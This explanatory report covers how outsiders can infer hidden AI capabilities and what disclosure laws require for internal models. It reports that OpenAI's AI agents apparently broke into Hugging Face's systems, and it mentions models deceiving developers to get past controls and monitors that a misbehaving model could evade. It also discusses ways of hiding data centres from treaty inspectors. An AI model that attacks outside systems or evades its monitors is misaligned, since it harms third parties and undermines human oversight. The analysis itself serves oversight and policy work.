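In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by anything, and he was looking through foreign journals for responses but found none. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on an atomic bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project.

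Flyorov had good reason to infer secret work from the lack of American papers on fission, because physicists had published nearly 100 papers on the subject in the year after its discovery and were unlikely to have all lost interest at once. But the lack of papers showed only that the Americans thought the subject was worth hiding. They had begun withholding papers in 1940, more than two years before anyone had a working reactor, so Flyorov had found evidence of a research programme but couldn't tell from it whether there had been a breakthrough.

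### What silence is worth

Suppose that Fernhill, the invented company from earlier sections, stops publishing about mathematical proofs. Before that, an outsider thought there was a 10% chance that Fernhill had made a breakthrough. Suppose also that 90% of companies with a breakthrough stop publishing, and 10% of companies without one do. Out of 1,000 companies like Fernhill, 100 would have a breakthrough, and 90 of those would stop publishing. Of the other 900, 90 would also stop. Half of the companies that stopped would have a breakthrough, so the outsider's estimate should rise to 50%.

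Now suppose that managers block most papers anyway, so companies without a breakthrough are silent 60% of the time. Then 540 companies without a breakthrough are silent, along with 90 that have one, so the estimated chance that a silent company has a breakthrough rises to only 14% (90 of 630).

The general rule is:

odds after silence = odds before × (chance of silence with a breakthrough ÷ chance of silence without one)

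The ratio is 9 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. If a company is equally likely to be silent either way, the ratio is 1 and its silence is not evidence. Routine secrecy therefore removes the kind of evidence Flyorov relied on. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now routinely withhold so much that a missing paper from either means little. If DeepSeek, which has published its training methods, suddenly stopped publishing, that would be stronger evidence.

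Outsiders have several other indicators, some of which arrive much earlier than others:

| Indicator | What it can detect | When it arrives | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | What public models can do | Days or weeks after release | Models outgrow the tests |
| Chip purchases and data-centre power | Capacity for large training runs | During construction, often long before training | Doesn't show what the chips are doing |
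| Hiring and departures | New projects and internal disputes | Sometimes before the work starts | Ordinary career moves look the same |
| Patents | Methods a company wants to own | Usually 18 months after filing | Companies keep training methods as trade secrets |
| Leaks and whistleblowers | Almost anything | Days to decades later | Sources know only part of the story |
| Incidents | Abilities a company didn't mean to reveal | Days or weeks after the event | Rare, and mostly about hacking |
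| Evaluators with early access | Unreleased models and internal data | From weeks before release to months after | Short tests and redacted reports |

### Tests of released models

Tests of a company's public models give a minimum for what the company can do. The best-known test, from the evaluation group METR, estimates how long a programming task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The test works only if the model fails some of the tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated that the model could handle tasks of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Extrapolating from such uncertain estimates to a hidden model is little better than guessing.

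The scores may also exaggerate how useful a model is. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. Real work was messier than the benchmark tasks, and the AI could reliably handle only much shorter pieces of it. From June to October, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than expected from METR's chart. A secret model with very high scores might therefore help its owner less than outsiders fear. But Naam relies on data that companies choose to release, and he used little from Anthropic because it had published less detail.

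### Chips, buildings and electricity

Much of the research on finding covert AI projects comes from people who want countries to agree on limits to AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training. Neither country would trust such an agreement if the other could easily hide a large data centre.

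In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a data centre would have to be for outsiders to overlook it. They measured size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. The last column below adds a rough calculation of how much computation each site could do in 100 days, assuming 10¹⁵ calculations a second per chip and 35% efficiency.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | Training calculations in 100 days |
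|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Very large cooling plant | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 3 × 10²³ |

Outsiders can spot large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips could fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a tower makes such a building stand out. An automated classifier that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is trying to hide them. They acknowledge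 that this threshold rests on a single analysis of open data and that intelligence agencies may do better.

In 100 days, a site of that size could do about three times as many calculations as DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed. A 1,000-chip site, which satellites would probably miss, would need about 11 months to train one such model and more than 40 years to do as many calculations as Epoch AI estimates Grok 4 needed. A small hidden site could therefore produce a good model, but not one that needs the largest amounts of computing power.

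Electricity records are less distinctive, because aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines. A state could also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

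Chip sales provide a separate check. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. Outsiders know who owns most of the chips, but not exactly where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, because a million H100s in one place would need at least 1,000 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear power station produces.

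Deliberate concealment makes all of these methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think that 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide but that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000, though they didn't study concealment in much detail. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a finished underwater site might escape detection completely. Outsiders would have a better chance of detecting it during construction, by watching the yards that make large pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. Large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is very difficult underwater. A data centre in an old mine would be easier to maintain, and its builders could pass off the construction as mining.

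### Hidden algorithms and known data centres

A new algorithm is much harder to detect than a large training run, because developing one may take only a few researchers and enough computing power for small tests. Fernhill, for example, could test its proof method on 100 H100s in a shipping container without giving outsiders a reason to look.

A better algorithm can also make the eventual training run harder to find. If Fernhill's method cut the computing power needed to train a model by 90%, the run could move from a 10,000-chip site to a 1,000-chip one. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would start monitoring at 16 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, but no satellite could pick out a site that small.

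A secret project can also share a building with public ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how a country could hide extra chips in a secret room at a declared data centre, or move them around during an inspection. Inspectors could respond with cameras, equipment that detects chips and searches of everything leaving the site.

A company faces no such inspections and can train a secret model on chips it already has. If Fernhill owned 100,000 chips and moved 10,000 of them from serving customers to a secret training run, the building would look the same and its electricity use would hardly change. Outsiders could detect the change only through the staff or the computer records. Estimates based on chips and power therefore work best for a project that starts from nothing, such as a new government programme, and worst for the companies most likely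 to have an advanced hidden model.

### People, patents, leaks and accidents

A company that starts a large project often has to hire for it, so job adverts can reveal a plan before there are any results. But a careful company can word its adverts vaguely or reassign people it already employs. The continued public presence of leading researchers, which people sometimes use to argue that no government can have a secret AI programme, is weaker evidence when those researchers no longer publish their main work. Someone at a secretive company could move to a government project, or work on one without moving, and leave no gap in the literature.

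Departures are also easy to misread. After OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023, many people online guessed that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had seen a frightening breakthrough. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever instead described concerns about Altman's honesty and treatment of other executives.

Some of the rumours were based on a real project. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a discovery called Q*. It could solve only school-level mathematics, but some employees thought it might be a step towards AGI. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and the resulting model, o1-preview, came out almost ten months after the first leak. The leak correctly indicated that OpenAI had a new approach to reasoning, but it gave outsiders no way to judge how good the approach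 was, and some imagined something much more powerful than o1-preview.

Whistleblowers may be able to provide documents as well as rumours, though how safely they can do so depends on the law. They may also know only their own part of a project, as Apple employees did when the company was at its most secretive.

Outsiders see patent applications late, because patent offices usually publish them 18 months after the inventor first files. An American inventor who doesn't apply abroad can ask for the application to stay confidential until the patent is granted. Patents are more useful for reconstructing the past than for estimating current capabilities, because the filing date proves that a company had an idea by then.

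Outsiders also sometimes learn about hidden capabilities by accident. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, disclosed that somebody had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that a large group of its own AI agents had probably done it. METR investigated the episode that August. Outsiders thus learned that OpenAI's agents could carry out a real attack, an ability the company had not planned to demonstrate. Such incidents show that an ability exists but not how reliably a model can use it, and outsiders can learn only from attacks that somebody notices.

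Several weak signs can add up to stronger evidence. Suppose that Fernhill is 1.5 times as likely to go silent if it has a breakthrough as if it doesn't, and three times as likely to place a sudden large order for chips. If the two signs are independent, seeing both raises the estimated probability of a breakthrough from 10% to 33%. But if a bigger, more secretive company had just bought Fernhill, the takeover could explain both signs, and the calculation would overstate the probability.

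### Evaluators with early access

Evaluators can test a model before the public knows it exists, though many get little time. According to miclchen, the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of the model 12 days before the release. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, advises that evaluating a substantially new system often requires at least 20 business days.

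Evaluators also depend on the companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, and the other three cover open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

METR got much deeper access to Anthropic in 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal staff surveys, and they interviewed about 15 people. The interviews excluded the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused to hand over information in a few cases.

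METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was unsure about that too.

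In its system card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. When METR added newer internal models, the estimate rose to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The increase is small compared with the uncertainty. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that a single jump when Mythos appeared could still explain the data from public models alone, and that the internal models rule this out. He also notes that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. That suggests public evidence can lead even well-informed people to underestimate what is happening inside a company.

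The size of the effect is open to doubt. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation METR offered is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

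The public can't check most of this, because the agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them.

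Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers varied within a few weeks. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a newer arrangement under which METR can publish without approval.

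| METR's work | What it could see | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risks, 20 October | The internal version of one risk report | Veto the review or redact any part; it did neither |
| Assessment of AI research, 5 November | Internal test scores, training data, surveys, interviews | Redact anything non-public; it removed most of the key evidence |
| Six embedded staff, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Redact limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture |

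METR is the only evaluator on Anthropic's newest terms. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, SecureBio and other evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need permission to publish. Their silence, like a company's, is weak evidence because outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator found nothing or wasn't allowed to publish what it found.

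Even a heavily redacted review can correct a company's public account. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the company might plausibly have passed two overall. METR used figures in that version to calculate that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which someone who had read only the public version would have had less reason to suspect.

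### How release dates distort forecasts

Charts of AI progress usually plot each model by its release date, as the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does for its tests of how well models can work independently. Release dates are easy to find, but the models had these capabilities before they were released.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how long a company can have a model before releasing it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw three unreleased models, which it called Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. All three were still unreleased when METR published its report on 5 November. A chart based on release dates would therefore place Model 2 at least three months after Anthropic finished training it, which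 is half the six-month gap that people often guess.

A constant delay makes such a chart late but doesn't change its slope. If the delay changes, the chart also gives the wrong speed. Suppose that Fernhill finishes one model each January and that each is better than the last by the same amount:

| Delay before releasing the first model | Delay before releasing the second | Time between releases | Apparent speed of progress |
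|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 12 months | Correct |
| 1 month | 4 months | 15 months | 20% too slow |
| 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | 33% too fast |

Fernhill's researchers made the same progress in every row. If companies started keeping their models in-house for longer, as Stix and colleagues predict, progress could appear to slow to outsiders just as the hidden models were pulling further ahead. Competition that pushed companies to release sooner would have the opposite effect.

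Forecasters could correct for this by using the date when training finished, but companies seldom disclose it. They could instead subtract a typical delay, but it is hard to choose one when the documented gaps range from three weeks to seven months. Forecasters don't need the correction to predict when customers, or criminals who rely on public models, will get a capability, but they do need it to predict when a company will start using that capability to build its next model. If a trend in releases points to December 2027 and the usual delay is three months, the company will have had the model since September.

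The faster AI progresses, the more capability a delay of the same length hides. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a three-month delay hides about 3.5 points. If the whole frontier sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, a three-month delay would hide seven points.

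## What developers must disclose to governments and the public

Many AI rules require developers to report on a model when they release it, so a model used only by a developer's own staff may never appear in a report.

### Rules that wait for a release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, other than one that mainly helps to develop or evaluate it. If Claude Mythos Preview was large enough for the law to cover, Anthropic had to publish a report for it, because outside organisations used it. OpenAI didn't have to publish one for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved, and wouldn't have had to however much its own staff used the model.

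Release is a convenient trigger for disclosure because it is public and has a date, and most of the harm people worried about came from customers misusing a model. But a model used only inside the company can also do damage. It might introduce flaws into the code that trains its successor, and OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face.

Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the US and Europe. In most, "deploy" could cover internal use if a regulator or court read it broadly. California's definition rules out that reading for SB 53's transparency reports.

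California, New York and Illinois partly fill the gap with a second duty that doesn't depend on release. About every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

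A state could learn from these summaries that a hidden model is dangerous. But the laws don't require developers to report the model's test scores, the date staff began using it, or how far ahead it is of the company's public models.

### The rules in December 2026

| Regime | Who it covers | Does it reach unreleased models? | What developers report | Who sees it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
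| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Partly, through summaries of internal risk | Safety framework; report at release; internal-risk summaries; serious incidents within 15 days | The public sees the first two; the state emergency office sees the rest | $1 million per violation |
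| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Partly, as in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; also the company's main owners | As in California, but an office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same size thresholds | Partly, as in California | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The public sees a redacted audit; the emergency agency and attorney general see confidential reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
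| EU AI Act and code of practice | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties usually start at 10²⁵ calculations | Mostly not, though a company may have to notify the EU before release | Technical documents, risk reports, serious incidents, a summary of training data | Mostly the EU's AI Office; the public sees the data summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
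| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Yes, its controls apply during training | Findings of internal teams and outside auditors | A committee of the company's own board | None |

The three state laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. Some differences still matter for secrecy. In California, a developer can replace the three-month schedule for its internal-risk summaries with another reasonable one by telling the state in writing, but under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state has to agree to the change. New York's regulator can also write new rules on what companies must report or publish, so it could ask for more detail about internal models without a new law.

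Illinois went furthest by requiring audits. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, bars the auditor from having a financial stake in the company or a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the company may require it to read them on site without taking notes. The company then has 30 days to publish the audit report with redactions. The state agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees everything. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

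In Europe, most duties begin when a company puts a model on the EU market. But a company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for extra duties, and that can happen before release. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which asks them to describe how they have used a model themselves, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". These descriptions can reveal months of internal use, but usually only once the company is about to sell the model.

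All these laws have gaps that matter for hidden research. A company that sold nothing and relied on investors' money would be the most secretive kind of developer, but the American laws wouldn't make it report on internal risk because it would have no revenue. The size thresholds also miss some strong models. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about a tenth of the American threshold and just under the European one. None of the laws would expose a secret government programme. New York and Illinois define a developer as a non-governmental body, and the AI Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military or national security purposes.

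The threshold for reporting incidents is also high. In all three states, an incident generally has to cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, or involve a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so it's not clear these laws would have required OpenAI to report it.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. If a secret method is worth $10 million a month to Fernhill, the invented company from earlier sections, a $1 million fine would equal what the method is worth in about three days. A European fine could be much larger, up to €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover.

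### The White House accord and voluntary testing

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls on each model, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. These controls apply to training as well as deployment, so the accord as written covers unreleased models more directly than the state laws do.

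The US AI accord requires very little disclosure. A company's external auditor reports to the company's own board, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. Trump called it morally binding, which means nobody can enforce it in court. The accord allows that its measures might later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

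The government also runs a voluntary programme for testing models before release. Trump set it up by executive order on 2 June 2026, 17 months after he revoked President Biden's order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results. PPC Land (2026) calls this "a full circle". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told Fortune (2026) that the new order was an important step. According to a blog post by Alex Goryachev, those three companies and Meta had joined by early August, and testing could start up to 30 days before a public release. Thirty days would be longer than many outside testers have had, but the testing period could be shorter.

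The programme may be less voluntary in practice. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government imposed the export controls that took two of Anthropic's models off the market, so companies have good reason to cooperate. The public has gained much less than officials, who receive the test results. Fortune reported in August that the government was also keeping its AI rulebook private.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since let six METR staff work there on the terms described earlier. It is less clear what OpenAI has done to keep its promise. Earlier that year, METR had examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint risk report, so OpenAI has at least accepted outside scrutiny of unreleased models before.

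### What developers could disclose about internal models

The laws don't specify in any detail what developers should disclose about internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes a list of questions. They cover any model that a company uses for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data, whether or not customers can use it. The more common definition of internal deployment covers only models that nobody outside the company can use, so a company could stop reporting on a model as soon as it released it, even if the model was still rewriting the company's training code.

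The questions about capabilities cover how an internal model relates to the company's public ones, where it is much better, how it scores on a few public tests of programming and AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing it uses. The answers would show outsiders how fast the company is progressing in secret. They could also alert rivals to a new training run, and rivals who saw a company moving computing power from customers to internal work might speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and the public after a short delay, or publishing summaries that don't reveal exact amounts of computing power.

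Questions about usage cover what tasks the models do, whether they run unsupervised for seconds or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. An accident is likely to be worse if a model works alone for a day on its successor's training data than if it suggests code for an engineer to check. The answers might reveal how a company organises its research, or embarrass it if few people check the work. The company can tell the public only that staff use the model for programming and research, and give a regulator the details in confidence. This doesn't protect the company if the regulator objects to what it learns, and Charnock and colleagues don't think it should.

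Safety mitigations include the systems that monitor a model and the company's own attempts to defeat those systems. Outsiders can find weaknesses that the company missed. David Rein, a METR researcher, for example, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Safety mitigations are also the riskiest information to disclose, because a detailed description of a monitor could help a thief or a misbehaving model evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider methods for shaping a model's behaviour fairly safe to publish, but would share details of the safeguards that catch violations only with trusted reviewers.

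Governance covers who can use a model, what they may not use it for, and what the company does if the model behaves badly. For example, Anthropic has disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before making it widely available to staff. This information shows whether a few insiders control a powerful system and whether anyone could stop them. Disclosing it carries less technical risk, but a company that has to publish its failings may avoid looking for them. It may also defend weak rules by pointing to a competitor with weaker ones.

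Charnock and colleagues give priority to four questions that they think are useful and cheap to answer:

- Where are internal models much more capable than public ones?
- What safety measures apply to them?
- What worrying behaviour does the company look for, and what will it do if it finds some?
- How much of the work on training frontier models does a human expert review?

They recommend a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. A section in a system card would take less effort, but would leave out internal work unrelated to the model the card describes.

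### An example: Fernhill's internal model

Suppose that Fernhill has $800 million in yearly revenue and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The model proves theorems that no public model can, and is also good at breaking into banks' computers. About 200 employees use it, and it writes much of the code for training the next model. Fernhill doesn't plan to release it. It could divide the information like this:

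| | To the public | To a regulator in confidence | To nobody outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | An internal model is well ahead in mathematics and hacking | Test scores, the date staff got access, examples of break-ins on test systems | How Fernhill trained it, and the weights |
| Usage | Staff use it for programming and research | It works alone for up to six hours; experts review 70% of its changes to training code | The code itself |
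| Safety mitigations | A second model monitors it, and Fernhill has tested the monitor | Which attacks got past the monitor | Exact detection rules, except to an auditor on site |
| Governance | About 200 people have access; nobody may let the model change its own weights | Names of those in charge, and past violations | Personal details of other staff |

Under SB 53, the public would learn much less than the first column contains. Fernhill would have to publish a framework describing how it manages internal risk in general, but it wouldn't have to reveal that this model exists. The state would receive a summary of any risk assessment, which might include some of the second column if Fernhill wrote a detailed one.

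Fernhill might not want to publish even the first column, because rivals would learn that better theorem-proving is possible. It could tell the regulator immediately and wait three months to publish the line about theorem-proving. Delaying the claim about hacking is harder to justify, because banks might need the warning.

### Objections and replies

Companies worry that governments will leak what they report. The fear is reasonable, since a US government employee accidentally exposed access to dozens of xAI's internal models in 2025. But a report needn't contain weights or training code, so leaking one would do far less harm than leaking those. Under SB 53, only officials with a specific need to know can see the summaries companies submit, which are also exempt from public records requests.

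Rivals could learn something even from a heavily edited public report. Delaying publication of the most sensitive items, or reporting them confidentially, deals with most of this problem. The state laws let companies redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The weakness is that the company itself decides what counts as a trade secret.

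Reporting also takes time and money. Charnock and colleagues didn't measure the cost, but they expect most of it to come from preparing the first report, after which companies can reuse material from their system cards and internal tests. The American laws exempt smaller companies from most of the work. For a company with $500 million in revenue, having a few staff write four summaries a year is a modest burden. Frequent tests of internal models would cost more, because the most relevant ones need a lot of computing power and are difficult to run reliably.

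The objection that outsiders can't check what a company reports is harder to answer. Fernhill could tell California that experts review 70% of the model's changes when the real figure is 20%, and an official reading the summary couldn't tell. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because people can later hold their published frameworks against them. That seems too optimistic about a company that believes its rivals are weeks behind, especially since the fines are small.

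Employees and auditors offer better protection against false reports. SB 53 forbids developers to use contracts to stop employees from reporting serious dangers or violations to the authorities, but only if those employees' jobs include managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer without that role who noticed a false figure would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The auditors in Illinois will be able to compare reports with internal records, but their task is to check whether a company follows the law and its own framework. A clean audit may therefore mean little if the framework is vague and easy to follow.

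A company could also have nothing to report because it didn't look for risks, since the state laws require a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk. The laws make this harder by also requiring a large developer to describe in a framework how it assesses such risks. It can be fined for not doing what it describes.

### What confidential reports leave out

A regulator wants to know whether Fernhill's model is dangerous and whether anybody is watching it, which a summary and a few test results can show. Scientists want to know why training on failed proofs works, repeat the experiment and build on it, and a confidential report to the regulator would not help them do that, even if it were completely honest.

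The legally required public reports disclose little more. Under SB 53, the basic transparency report covers matters such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Developers don't have to explain the training data, computing power or method in these reports. Each state will also publish a yearly report on incidents, starting with California in January 2027, but will combine the details and remove the companies' names.

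GCHQ kept public-key encryption secret for more than 20 years, and outside researchers had to discover it again. Confidential reporting on AI could create a similar divide, in which a few officials and auditors know how capable the most advanced models are while academics and the public judge by released models. That is still better than no outsider knowing, and a regulator who sees a dangerous model can act without publishing anything. But nobody else can correct the regulator's mistakes, and the reports don't help forecasters working from public data that is months out of date.

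Confidential information can become part of the scientific record later if a law sets a date for releasing it. SB 53 makes companies keep unredacted documents for five years but doesn't make them publish the documents afterwards. A rule that made them public after two or three years would do companies little harm, since rivals seem to catch up with most methods much sooner. The rule would still have to exclude material that remained dangerous, such as instructions for making weapons.

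### Rules that rely on published research

Some rules depend on what researchers publish. SB 53 doesn't count a risk from information that a model gives out if people can already find much the same information elsewhere. Whether a model's advice about a dangerous chemical counts may therefore depend on whether chemists have published similar information. From January 2027, a California agency must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model, taking account of the scientific literature.

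The literature is a much better guide to some subfields, such as cryptography, than to others, such as language models or trading. An agency that judged each subfield's risk by its papers would see the most risk where researchers are most open. It could then place the heaviest rules on academics and open-weight developers while overlooking companies that had stopped publishing.

Publishing can also help keep research open. The 1985 American directive keeps federally funded university research open only if it is the kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share. A university cryptographer can easily show that her work qualifies, but a university team that uses a company's unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement might find that harder.

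Regulators therefore need different evidence for different subfields. They can judge a theorem from a paper, but they need live experiments and user data to judge a recommendation system, and driving and accident records to judge a self-driving car. For language models, they need to test the internal version or inspect the company's records.
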